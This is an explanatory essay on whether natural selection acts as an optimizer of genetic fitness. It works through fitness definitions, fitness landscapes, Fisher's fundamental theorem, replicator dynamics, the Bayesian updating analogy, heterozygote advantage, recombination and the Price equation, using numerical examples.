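# Natural selection as an optimizer of genetic fitness: what the comparison explains and where it fails

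## What a population under selection is, and what an optimizer is

Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences in survival and reproduction change the make-up of a population over generations. Since the 1930s, biologists have often described it as optimization, in which a population climbs towards higher fitness roughly as a computer search climbs towards a better solution. In some mathematical models this description is exactly right. In *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) looked for the conditions under which it holds. They start from the view, which population geneticists accept, that selection maximizes fitness only in very simple models.

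### Populations, genes and inheritance

A population is a group of organisms of one species that live in the same place and, if the species is sexual, breed with one another. Heredity is the passing of genetic material from parents to offspring, which is why offspring resemble their parents. A gene is a section of DNA that codes for a protein or another product the cell uses. Its position on the chromosome is its locus, and the alternative versions that can occupy that locus are alleles. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* (Drossel, 2018) sets out this usage for physicists. An organism's genotype is the combination of alleles it carries, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that genotype in a particular environment.

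Parents pass on alleles as distinct units and not as a blend, so allele frequencies stay the same unless some evolutionary force changes them (Charlesworth 2001, *Population Genetics*). Selection is a difference in survival or reproductive success that goes with a difference in genotype or phenotype. Mutation is a heritable change in the genetic material that occurs regardless of whether it would be useful. Recombination puts existing alleles together in new combinations during sexual reproduction. Genetic drift is random change in allele frequencies that occurs because a finite population passes on only a sample of its alleles.

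Mutation is rare at any one site. Charlesworth gives a rate of between one and five changes per ten billion sites per cell generation for microbes with DNA genomes. For most purposes, he treats mutation as a source of variation rather than something that determines the direction of evolution.

### Absolute, relative and mean fitness

"Fitness" refers to several quantities, and much confusion about optimization comes from conflating them. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) define absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. Because this is an expected number, a falling branch that kills a hardy plant before it sets seed does not make the plant's type less fit. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) separates type fitness, a property of a genotype or phenotype,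 from token fitness, a property of one organism in its own circumstances, and ties natural selection to type fitness.

Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by a reference value, usually the population average. Mean fitness is the average fitness of the population's members.

Take 100,000 asexual organisms in a habitat that has turned bad. Of these, 90,000 belong to type A, with an absolute fitness of 0.8, and 10,000 to type B, with 0.9. Parents die after reproducing. Mean fitness is 0.81, so the relative fitness of A is about 0.99 and that of B about 1.11. One generation later 72,000 A and 9,000 B remain. B has lost a tenth of its numbers, yet its share has gone up from 10 to 11.1 per cent, which is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness. If chance plays no part, the arithmetic continues like this:

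| Generation | Population | Number of B | Share of B | Mean absolute fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.810 |
| 1 | 81,000 | 9,000 | 11% | 0.811 |
| 10 | 13,150 | 3,487 | 27% | 0.827 |
| 20 | 2,253 | 1,216 | 54% | 0.854 |

The fitter type spreads and mean fitness rises in every generation, but the population will still go extinct, because mean fitness here cannot exceed 0.9 and a population needs a mean fitness of at least 1 to replace itself.

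*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) gives the general condition for a one-gene model. A sudden change in the environment cuts the absolute fitness of the common type to 1 − *r*, and a rare allele adds *s* to that. The allele tends to increase in frequency whenever *s* is above zero, because changes in frequency depend only on the difference between the types. It can save the population only if *s* is larger than *r*. In the table, *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1.

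Adaptation strong enough to reverse a population's decline may still come too late to save it. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* models 200 plants whose mean fitness has dropped to 0.88 because the snow melts early. Without evolution, the population falls below two plants by the 38th generation. With selection on leaf structure, the expected number of plants falls to 20 and then recovers, but when the model includes chance in births and deaths, four of ten simulated populations die out.

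A model that assigns only relative fitness cannot represent any of this. As Smith and colleagues explain, the modeller sets the population size from outside, and it stays there however poorly the organisms do. If relative fitness is measured against the current average, its mean is 1 in every generation by definition. The claim that selection raises mean fitness therefore has content only when the reference value stays fixed.

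Selection can also favour one type over another when both have the same expected number of offspring. Smith and colleagues consider organisms that give birth at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Each leaves two offspring on average over its life, and the lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, each organism still leaves two offspring on average, but the lineage grows twice as fast. After a disaster has thinned out the population, selection favours the faster-growing type.

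### An ordinary optimization problem

An optimization problem starts with a set of options and an objective function, which gives each option a score. Somebody wants the score to be as high (or as low) as possible. A procedure then moves among the options in search of a good one.

Suppose a machine has three switches, each off (0) or on (1), and its owner wants the highest output. Setting 000 yields 2 units, 100 yields 4, 010 and 001 each yield 3, 110 and 101 each yield 1, 011 yields 5, and 111 yields 6. The owner starts at 000, flips one switch at a time at random, keeps the flip if output rises, and undoes it if not.

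If the owner starts with the first switch, the machine reaches 100 and stays there, because flipping any one switch from 100 lowers the output. Such a setting is called a local optimum. The global optimum, the best setting of all, is 111. If the owner starts with the second or third switch, the search goes through 011 to 111. A more careful owner, who tries all three flips and takes the one with the largest gain, does worse in this case and ends at 100 every time. A search that never accepts a loss can therefore still finish well short of the best setting, and how far short depends on the starting point and the rule for moving as well as on the scores.

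The trap exists because the effect of one switch depends on the other two. Geneticists call this kind of dependence among mutations epistasis. Without epistasis, each mutation adds its own fixed amount to fitness, so there is a single peak and every beneficial step leads towards it.

### How the population became a climber

The picture of a population climbing toward higher fitness goes back to two works of the early 1930s. In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a theorem that linked the rate of increase in fitness to the genetic variance in fitness, and for decades nearly everyone read it as a statement about the average fitness of a population. At a congress in 1932, the American geneticist Sewall Wright presented a contour map of peaks and valleys. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright provided the map because the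 organizer of the congress feared that biologists would not follow his mathematics without pictures.

Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, traces how the two ideas merged. Wright repeatedly cited Fisher's theorem to describe how selection pushes a population up a surface of mean fitness. Fisher rejected this use. He wrote in 1941 that selection acts on individuals, but Wright's equation treated selection as though the average condition of the species governed it. In 1958 he added that natural populations do not, in general, have a quantity that never decreases.

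Wright did not believe that selection finds the best combination of genes either. He introduced the hill-climbing picture to biology in his 1932 paper as part of an argument about where selection gets stuck. In his account, selection carries a species to the nearest peak, and he saw the problem of evolution as how the species gets from there to a higher one. His answer involved drift in small, partly isolated groups.

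Biologists now use "fitness landscape" for two different maps. The genotype landscape assigns a fitness to each genotype, and two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at a single locus. If the three switches are treated as loci with two alleles each, the machine's table of outputs is such a landscape. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) uses the same layout, with a local maximum at 100 and the global maximum at 111. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes movement on this map as an adaptive walk, in which the population steps from one genotype to a fitter neighbour. Each step may go to a fitter neighbour chosen at random or, in a greedy walk, to the fittest neighbour. The walk is an idealization for strong selection and rare mutation, when nearly all members of the population share one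 genotype at any moment.

The mean-fitness landscape assigns an average fitness to each possible composition of the population. Its horizontal axes are genotype or allele frequencies, and the whole population is one point on it. Bratus and colleagues give an example with three types whose fitnesses are 3, 2 and 1. An equal mixture of the best and worst types has a mean fitness of 2. The mean fitness of any mixture is the average of the three fitnesses, weighted by the frequency of each type, so the surface is a flat, tilted triangle. Its highest corner is the population made up only of the fittest type.

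Wright's own drawing mixed the two maps. Pigliucci points out that it looks like a continuous surface over gene frequencies, although Wright meant its points to be separate genotypes, and genotypes cannot be arranged on a page so that all neighbours touch.

Whether a population is trapped on a lower peak depends on which genotypes it contains as well as on their fitness values. In the three-locus example, the genotype landscape has two peaks, 100 and 111. But in a very large asexual population that already contains all eight genotypes, mean fitness as a function of genotype frequencies has only one peak, at 111. Selection alone will bring that population there, because 111 outgrows the rest. A population made up entirely of 100 must wait for mutations, and any one mutation from 100 is harmful.

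Both maps, in their usual form, also assume that fitness depends on genotype alone, which Drossel calls generally incorrect. Fitness also depends on climate, the other members of the population, competitors, predators and parasites. A fixed landscape can still be a good approximation over short periods, or in a laboratory where conditions stay constant for many generations. Elsewhere, the fitness of genotypes changes as the population evolves, sometimes because of that evolution.

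### Three claims that people run together

People who say that evolution optimizes fitness may mean that selection raises a population's mean fitness, that selection produces organisms that behave as if they maximized fitness, or that organisms want fitness. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The claim about populations concerns how an average changes over time. It holds in every generation in the table of types A and B, but we can't infer from it how well made the organisms are, because B may be a poor design that is only slightly better than A.

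The claim about traits underlies a large part of the study of animal behaviour and life histories. *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework* describes the method as choosing a fitness function, using an optimization procedure to find the trait or behaviour that maximizes it, and taking the result as the prediction. It also warns that the choice of function is generally subjective. Pigliucci mentions a more modest view, in which selection only removes traits that are not good enough, so a trait may remain well below the best possible one.

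Traits can also improve while average fitness stays the same. Suppose a tree taller than its neighbours gets more light. Selection then favours height, and each tree may end up with about the best height it could have, given the trees around it. But a forest of tall trees need not leave more offspring per tree than a forest of short ones. On Frank's reading, Fisher held that better competitors typically cancel the gains from selection, because no population can grow or shrink for long.

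Knowing that a trait helps an organism reproduce doesn't tell us what the organism wants, or whether it wants anything. A bacterium can divide at close to the best possible rate without having any wants. A dog wants food, warmth and company, but it need not want surviving offspring.

For the machine with three switches, the objective was the owner's output. A random flip proposed each change, a comparison of two outputs determined whether it was kept, and the search ended when no flip helped. Anyone who calls a population an optimizer needs to explain the same four things: what the objective is, since growth rate and lifetime reproduction can favour different types; what proposes changes, since mutation takes no account of their use; what accepts them, since chance can remove a better type while it is still rare; and where the process ends, if it does, since the environment and the competitors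 also change.

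## How selection raises mean fitness when each type's fitness is fixed

In one simple model, it can be proved that selection raises a population's mean fitness. The organisms reproduce asexually and without mutation, so every offspring has its parent's type. The population is so large that chance has no effect. Each type's fitness stays the same, however common or rare the type becomes. Few real populations meet these conditions for long, but the model shows the effect of selection alone.

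### The update rule

As with types A and B, a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness. If the type has a share *p* and an absolute fitness *w*, and the population's mean fitness is *W*, the new share is

*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *W*

A type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. These changes depend only on the ratios between fitnesses, which is why type B could spread through a population that was going extinct.

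If two equally common types have fitnesses of 3 and 4, mean fitness is 3.5. Selection raises the fitter type's share from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or 57.1 per cent, which raises mean fitness to about 3.571.

| Generation | Share of the better type | Mean fitness | Variance in fitness | Rise by the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 3.500 | 0.250 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 3.571 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
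| 2 | 64.0% | 3.640 | 0.230 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 88.2% | 3.882 | 0.104 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 98.7% | 3.987 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The ratio of the better type to the worse one multiplies by 4/3 each generation. After seven generations it is about 7.5 to 1, which gives the 88 per cent in the table. If the better type had started as one organism in a million, it would have needed 49 generations to make up more than half the population.

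### Why the rise equals the variance divided by the mean

The variance in fitness is the average squared difference between each organism's fitness and the population mean. At the start of the example, every organism is half a unit from the mean, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing this by the mean of 3.5 gives 0.071, which is the rise in mean fitness in the first generation.

Drossel proves that this holds for any number of types. The next generation's mean is the sum of *p*′ × *w* over all types. Putting *p* × *w* / *W* in place of *p*′ turns this into the sum of *p* × *w*², divided by *W*. Subtracting the old mean leaves

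*W*′ − *W* = (Σ *p* *w*² − *W*²) / *W*

The expression in brackets is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stays level only when all the types present have the same fitness, though their genotypes may still differ.

How fast mean fitness rises depends on how common the fitter type is, as well as on how large its advantage is. When that type is one in a million, the variance in fitness is about one millionth, and mean fitness rises by a third of a millionth in the first generation.

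*Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (Frank, 2012) gives the general rule for how selection changes any character that offspring inherit unchanged: the character's average changes by its covariance with fitness, divided by mean fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If every member of the fitter type is blue and the rest are grey, the share of blue organisms rises by seven percentage points in the first generation, even if colour makes no difference to survival. Fitness is a special case because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Selection can lower the average of any other character, including strength or lifespan, if the organisms with less of it leave more offspring.

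### Selection only changes the weights

A type with a share of zero still has a share of zero after the update, whatever its fitness. For this reason Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes the continuous version of the rule as "non-innovative". If a genotype with a fitness of 10 is possible but nobody in the population carries it, the population in the table will still approach a mean fitness of 4 and stay there. Mean fitness cannot exceed the fitness of the fittest type present at the start unless mutation or another source introduces a fitter one.

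The model of pure selection differs in an important way from the machine with three switches. The machine's owner kept trying new settings. In the model, every competitor is present from the first generation, and only the number of copies of each changes, so the process is closer to a contest among existing entries than to a search for new ones.

Selection also uses up the variation that drives it. In the example, the type with a fitness of 3 falls below one in a billion after 73 generations. A real population of a billion organisms would probably have lost it by then, but an infinite population never loses it completely, so the type could spread again if conditions changed in its favour.

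Drossel nevertheless considers it reasonable to neglect mutation and the effects of other organisms when selection pushes strongly in one direction, as when breeders choose animals for long fur or high milk yield. Her example from nature is the peppered moth in Britain. Pollution darkened the tree trunks, which made dark moths harder for birds to see. The dark form was already present, though rare, when the change began, and by the middle of the twentieth century it made up more than 90 per cent of the moths in polluted areas.

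### The replicator equation

Many organisms reproduce at all times and not in separate generations. For them it is easier to measure fitness as a growth rate *m*, the births minus the deaths per head per unit of time. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, starts from types that each grow at their own rate and works out what happens to their shares. The result is the replicator equation:

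d*p*/d*t* = *p* (*m* − *M*)

*M* is the population's mean growth rate. A type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its growth rate, *m*, exceeds *M*. If each type's growth rate is constant, *M* rises at a rate equal to the variance in *m*, with no division by the mean.

The two versions describe the same process in different units. A type that multiplies by *w* each generation has a growth rate equal to the natural logarithm of *w*. Fitnesses of 3 and 4 give growth rates of 1.099 and 1.386, and the difference of 0.288 means that the ratio of the second type to the first grows by a factor of 4/3 each generation. When all fitnesses are close to 1, the logarithm of *w* is nearly *w* − 1, so the two variance results are nearly the same.

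### In what sense the path is the steepest

Kimura's maximum principle is the claim that selection raises mean fitness as fast as possible, which is stronger than the claim that mean fitness rises in every generation. Bratus and colleagues point out that the principle becomes a precise theorem only if one replaces the ordinary measure of distance with one that the mathematician Siavash Shahshahani introduced in 1979.

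The steepest direction is the one with the largest gain per unit of distance travelled, so finding it requires a way to measure distance. How to do this is less obvious for two mixtures of types in a population than for two points on a hillside.

Suppose three types have growth rates of 3, 2 and 1 and make up 1, 19 and 80 per cent of the population. On an ordinary plot of the shares, mean fitness rises most steeply if the best type replaces the worst and the middle type stays at 19 per cent. Under selection, however, the middle type gains nearly all of the share that the worst type loses, because so few of the best type are there to reproduce. The mean growth rate is 1.21, so by the replicator equation the best type's share grows at a rate of 0.018 and the middle type's at 0.150, while the worst type's shrinks at 0.168. When Bratus and colleagues drew the paths that selection takes on a surface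 of mean fitness, the paths did not follow the direction of greatest increase.

Shahshahani's distance takes account of how common each type is. To find the length of a small step, one squares the change in each type's share, divides it by that share, adds the results and takes the square root. A change of one percentage point contributes about seven times as much length for a type at 1 per cent as for a type at 50 per cent. That change doubles the rare type's share but increases the common type's share by only a fiftieth.

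With this distance the comparison between the two directions comes out the other way:

| Direction from the mixture of 1, 19 and 80 per cent | Gain in mean growth rate per unit of ordinary distance | Gain per unit of Shahshahani's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the worst type with the best | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Follow the replicator equation | 0.82 | 0.43 |

No other direction exceeds 0.43 in the last column. The gain from a small step is the sum, over all types, of the change in share times *m* − *M*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gain is at most the length of the step times the standard deviation of the growth rates. It reaches that limit only if each change is proportional to *p* (*m* − *M*), as in the replicator equation.

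Statisticians arrived at Shahshahani's distance independently, so there are reasons to use it besides this result. Harper shows that it is the Fisher information metric, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from data. Up to a constant factor, it is the only metric that stays the same when data are reduced to a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses no relevant information. According to *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017), the same gradient is also associated with the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of random genetic drift.

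The result is therefore more than a matter of notation, but it concerns only the direction of the next small step. It does not imply that the population reaches the top in the shortest time, or that anything in the population compares possible routes. With fixed fitnesses, the surface of mean fitness is a tilted plane with no lower peaks, so a population can keep moving uphill without foresight and not get stuck below the top. In *Game changing mutation*, Edhan and Hellman (2025) state that in an asexual population with all types present and no mutation, mean fitness climbs at the maximal rate and the population approaches one made up entirely of the fittest genotype.

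*Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) extends the steepest-ascent result to traits that vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, and describes the path as a compromise between maximizing mean fitness and preserving diversity. This description fits the early stage of the three-type example, when the middle type spreads along with the best one. Once the mean growth rate exceeds 2, the middle type declines too, and with fixed fitnesses no diversity in growth rate survives in the long run.

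### The match with Bayesian updating

The update rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then divides by the total probability of the evidence so that the results add up to one. A type's share corresponds to the prior probability, its fitness to the likelihood, mean fitness to the total probability of the evidence, and its share in the next generation to the revised, or posterior, probability. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, found this match independently.

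Suppose somebody draws marbles from one of two bags, without knowing which bag it is, and puts each marble back. In one bag 40 per cent of the marbles are red, and in the other 30 per cent are. Before the first draw, the two bags are equally likely. After one red marble, the probability that it is the bag with more red marbles is 57.1 per cent, and after seven red marbles in a row it is 88.2 per cent. These probabilities exactly match the better type's shares after one and seven generations.

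Shalizi studied what updating does when every available hypothesis is wrong, and he first found his new mathematical results by comparing updating with replicators. Under his conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process that produced the data. If the marbles really came from a third bag with 60 per cent red, continued updating would still make the observer almost certain that they came from the bag with 40 per cent. In the same way, a population under pure selection converges on the best type it contains, however poor that type may be.

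A population with fixed fitnesses corresponds to an observer who gets the same piece of evidence every time, but real evidence varies from one draw to the next. A white marble counts in favour of the bag with fewer reds. If the marbles come from the bag with 40 per cent reds, the evidence for that bag builds up about 13 times more slowly, on average, than in an unbroken run of reds. Shalizi therefore compares updating to selection in a fluctuating environment with no source of new variation.

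Treating fitness as a likelihood in the full sense also raises a difficulty. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible observations must add up to one, so no hypothesis can give every observation a higher probability than its rival does. But a genotype can easily be fitter than its rival in all conditions. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove a version of this for two-player games in which expected payoffs serve as fitness. If one strategy does at least as well as another against every move of the opponent, and better against some, the payoffs cannot all be logarithms of probabilities that add up to one, and no adjustment that leaves the dynamics unchanged can make them so.

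Harper calls the similarity between selection and Bayesian updating formal, and it does not imply that anyone holds a belief. A genotype is not a statement that could be true or false, and a large share of the population means only that its carriers have left many descendants. The similarity also does not show that selection has an objective. Mean fitness corresponds to the total probability of the evidence, and someone who updates their beliefs after seeing red marbles is not trying to make red marbles more likely.

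A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, just as a type absent from the population stays absent under selection alone. Mutation can introduce absent types. Its counterpart in statistics is a prediction step that shifts probability between hidden states from one observation to the next. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) describes this correspondence for separate generations, and *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) makes it precise in continuous time.

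Whether a population learns about its environment in this process is harder to settle. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, connected selection with a measure of information but left open whether the link was more than an interesting analogy. His 2012 paper goes further and treats selection as the accumulation of information about the environment. It shows that the rise in the average logarithm of fitness equals the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the population before and after selection. In the example of fitnesses 3 and 4, both quantities are 0.0205 in the first generation. They must be equal because a type's relative fitness is the ratio of its new share to its old one. The equation therefore measures how far the shares have moved. Calling this knowledge of the environment also requires showing that the differences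 in fitness come from the environment.

### When the fitnesses themselves change

Baez lets each type's growth rate depend on the numbers of all the types, so fitness is no longer fixed. The change in mean fitness, *M*, then has two parts. The first comes from the types' shifting shares of the population and still equals the variance in growth rates. The second is the average change in the growth rates themselves, which can cancel or outweigh the first.

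Suppose, as a simple case of crowding, that the two types have growth rates of 3 − *N* and 4 − *N*, where *N* is the population size in suitable units. If *N* starts at 3.5 with the types equally common, the mean growth rate is zero. The difference between the two growth rates is always 1, so the better type takes over exactly as quickly as it would without crowding. As it does so, the mean growth rate rises temporarily, then returns to zero as the population approaches a size of 4.

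Baez's theorem concerns how fast a population's shares change, which crowding does not affect. He defines the Fisher speed as this rate, measured in Shahshahani's distance, and proves that its square equals the variance in fitness. (His abstract equates the variance with the speed itself, but the theorem has the square.) The result follows from substituting *p* (*m* − *M*) for each rate of change in the distance formula. In the crowding example, the variance is 0.25 at the start, so the speed is 0.5, with or without crowding. Baez concludes that variance in fitness brings change, though not necessarily progress in the sense of a higher mean.

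The theorem assumes very little about biology. Baez notes that almost any set of positive quantities fits its assumptions, as long as their rates of change depend only on their current sizes. Two savings accounts paying 3 and 4 per cent interest are an example. If nobody touches the money, the 4 per cent account holds a growing share of it, and the average interest rate on the total rises at a rate equal to the variance in interest rates between the accounts. Harper similarly regards Fisher's theorem and Kimura's principle as mathematical facts that happen to model evolution.

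## Sexual inheritance and Fisher's fundamental theorem

The proof that selection raises mean fitness requires every offspring to have its parent's genotype, which is not the case in sexual species. Each parent passes on a sample of its alleles, which combine with the other parent's alleles to form a genotype that may differ from both parents' genotypes. The LibreTexts chapter *One Locus Models of Selection* gives Socrates as an example. Some of his alleles may still exist, but his genotype disappeared when he died, however many children he had.

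Selection can therefore favour a combination of alleles in every generation while sexual reproduction keeps breaking it up, so only the individual alleles can accumulate. This leaves open whether mean fitness rises as successful alleles become more common, and how close this brings the population to the best genotype.

### Heterozygote advantage

Humans and most other animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A homozygote has two copies of the same allele, and a heterozygote has two different alleles. Sometimes the heterozygote is fitter than either homozygote. The best-known case is the sickle-cell allele in humans, where one copy protects against malaria but two cause severe anaemia.

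Suppose that *AA* organisms have a fitness of 0.8, *Aa* organisms 1, and *aa* organisms 0.2. A population of only heterozygotes would have a mean fitness of 1. If they mated with each other, on average a quarter of their offspring would be *AA*, half *Aa* and a quarter *aa*. Mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.75 in one generation, even though every parent had the best genotype and the environment did not change.

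If organisms mate at random and allele *A* has a frequency of *p*, the three genotypes have shares of *p*², 2*p*(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)². The mean fitness of such a population works out to

*W* = 0.84 − (*p* − 0.8)²

No value of *p* gives a mean fitness above 0.84, and selection brings the population to this maximum. A copy of *A* is paired with another *A* with probability *p* and with *a* otherwise, so its average fitness is 1 − 0.2*p*. The average fitness of *a* is 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Allele *A* is fitter than *a* when *p* is below 0.8 and less fit when *p* is above it, so selection moves *p* toward 0.8. At 0.8 both alleles have an average fitness of 0.84, and their frequencies stop changing.

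| Generation | Frequency of *A* | Share of heterozygotes | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 48% | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 45% | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.742 | 38% | 0.837 |
| 10 | 0.783 | 34% | 0.840 |
| Equilibrium | 0.800 | 32% | 0.840 |

The fittest genotype becomes rarer while mean fitness rises. Most of the gain comes from the loss of *aa* organisms, whose share falls from 25 to 4 per cent. That share can fall only if *A* becomes more common, which also replaces many heterozygotes with *AA* organisms.

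The mean fitness of the population in the table rises to the highest value that these two alleles allow under random mating. In *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Meir and Parkes (2015) cite proofs from the 1950s and 1960s that whenever a single locus determines fitness, the mean rises in every generation until the population reaches equilibrium.

A new allele can raise the limit on a population's mean fitness. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, considers a third allele that gives all its carriers the heterozygote's fitness, even those with two copies. In the example, its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population with a mean of 0.84, so its share would at first grow by 19 per cent per generation. It would eventually replace both older alleles, and the mean would reach 1. Biologists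 call the old equilibrium internally stable, because the existing alleles return to it after a disturbance, but not externally stable, because a new allele can disrupt it.

### Additive genetic variance

At the equilibrium of 0.8, the three genotypes still differ in fitness as much as before. This variance would raise mean fitness further in an asexual population, but not in the sexual one, because single alleles cannot carry these differences to the next generation.

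Geneticists measure the part of the variance in fitness that alleles can carry by giving each allele one number, its average effect. They predict a genotype's fitness by adding the effects of its two alleles to the population mean, and they choose the effects that minimize the mean squared error across the population. The variance of these predictions is the additive genetic variance in fitness. Drossel shows that with one locus and random mating, an allele's average effect is its average fitness minus the population mean.

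When both alleles have a frequency of 0.5, the population's mean fitness is 0.75. The average fitness of *A* is 0.9 and that of *a* is 0.6, so their effects are +0.15 and −0.15. When *A* has a frequency of 0.8, both effects are zero.

| Genotype | Actual fitness | Predicted fitness when *A* is at 0.5 | Predicted fitness when *A* is at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AA* | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| *Aa* | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
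| *aa* | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

At a frequency of 0.5 the predictions are poor, but they reflect that a copy of *A* raises fitness on average. Their variance is 0.045, out of a total variance in fitness of 0.1075. The rest comes from dominance, where the effect of one copy depends on the other copy. An offspring receives only one copy from each parent, so it cannot inherit a parent's pair. At equilibrium the total variance is still 0.0256, and none of it is additive.

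Additive genetic variance is a property of a population at a particular time. An allele's effect depends on which other alleles are common, so the same gene can contribute a lot of additive variance in one population and none in another.

For one locus, Drossel derives a rise in mean fitness equal to the additive genetic variance divided by the mean fitness. In the first generation of the example, this formula gives a rise of 0.045 / 0.75 = 0.06, while the actual rise is 0.05. The formula is accurate when allele frequencies change slowly. When *A* gains ten percentage points in one step, its advantage shrinks noticeably during that step, and the formula doesn't account for this.

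### How recombination can lower mean fitness

With more than one locus, mean fitness can fall even when the genotypes' fitnesses are fixed and organisms mate at random. The simplest case is haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. Suppose one locus has alleles *A* and *a*, and another has *B* and *b*. Genotypes *AB* and *ab* have a fitness of 1, while *Ab* and *aB* have a fitness of 0.5. For example, the two loci might encode two parts of an enzyme that works well only if the versions of the parts match.

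The population begins with equal numbers of *AB* and *ab*, so its mean fitness is 1. Half of all matings pair an *AB* organism with an *ab* organism. If recombination is free, each offspring receives its allele at one locus independently of its allele at the other, so half of the offspring from these matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and the mean falls to 0.875.

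Selection then removes some of the mismatched organisms, and recombination produces new ones. The last column shows the mean fitness the offspring would have if the parents in each generation reproduced in proportion to their fitness but copied themselves exactly.

| Generation | Share of *AB* and *ab* together | Mean fitness | Mean of the offspring if they were exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
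| 1 | 75% | 0.875 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.839 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.827 | 0.896 |
| Limit | 64% | 0.820 | 0.890 |

From generation 1 on, selection raises mean fitness by about 0.07 or less each generation, and recombination lowers it by at least as much. The two effects balance at a mean of 0.82, but only if *AB* and *ab* are exactly equally common. If one is slightly more common, recombination more often pairs its alleles with each other, and it eventually takes over and brings the mean back to 1. Mean fitness falls for several generations before that happens, so the process does not always increase it.

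In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed that selection does not always raise mean fitness when fitness depends on two loci. According to Van Cleve, the finding that recombination can reduce mean fitness was one of the results that led population geneticists to stop reading Fisher's theorem as a guarantee that mean fitness always increases.

A sexual population may also never reach an equilibrium. Meir and Parkes cite examples from the 1980s in which genotype frequencies cycle even though fitnesses are fixed. Because a cycling population returns to an earlier composition, neither mean fitness nor any other objective function that depends only on composition can increase in every generation.

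The cycles are rare, and constructing them took mathematicians some effort. Meir and Parkes also cite a proof that populations settle when fitness differences are small or the loci contribute nearly additively to fitness. Neither condition holds in the matching example, because a mismatch halves fitness and the value of *A* depends entirely on the other locus.

How often recombination slows adaptation in real organisms is an empirical question. *Evolution at 'Sutures' and 'Centers'* describes how de Visser and colleagues measured the fitness of all 32 combinations of five mutations in the mould *Aspergillus niger*, for each of two overlapping sets of mutations. Both fitness landscapes had several peaks. Recombination generally slowed or stopped the spread of the best genotype on both landscapes, although very rare recombination could speed it up on one.

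These measurements concern a few harmful mutations in one species. Recombination also has an advantage that models of infinite populations leave out. In a finite population, two useful mutations usually arise in different organisms. Recombination can bring them together, but without sex, one of them has to occur again in a carrier of the other. Moradigaravand and Engelstädter (2012), in *The Effect of Bacterial Recombination on Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, found that recombination generally slowed adaptation in their infinite populations, but that in finite ones this advantage could outweigh this slowing.

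### The Price equation

The opposing effects in the matching example illustrate a general rule called the Price equation, after George Price. It separates the change in any average into a part due to who reproduced and a part due to how offspring differ from their parents.

Let *q* be the share of parents of a certain type and *z* their value for some character, such as height. Let *q*′ be the share of the offspring generation that descends from those parents, and *z*′ the average value among those offspring. Frank's *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* makes clear that the labels belong to the parents. An offspring counts towards its parent's type whatever its own genotype, and an offspring with two parents counts half towards each parent's type.

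The change in the average is Σ *q*′*z*′ − Σ *qz*. Adding and subtracting Σ *q*′*z* gives

Δ*z̄* = Σ (*q*′ − *q*) *z* + Σ *q*′ (*z*′ − *z*)

If *w* is relative fitness, measured against the current average, then *q*′ = *qw*. The left-hand sum becomes Σ *q* (*w* − 1) *z*, which is the covariance between relative fitness and the character. The other becomes the average of *w* (*z*′ − *z*). The equation in its usual form is therefore

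Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* (*z*′ − *z*)]

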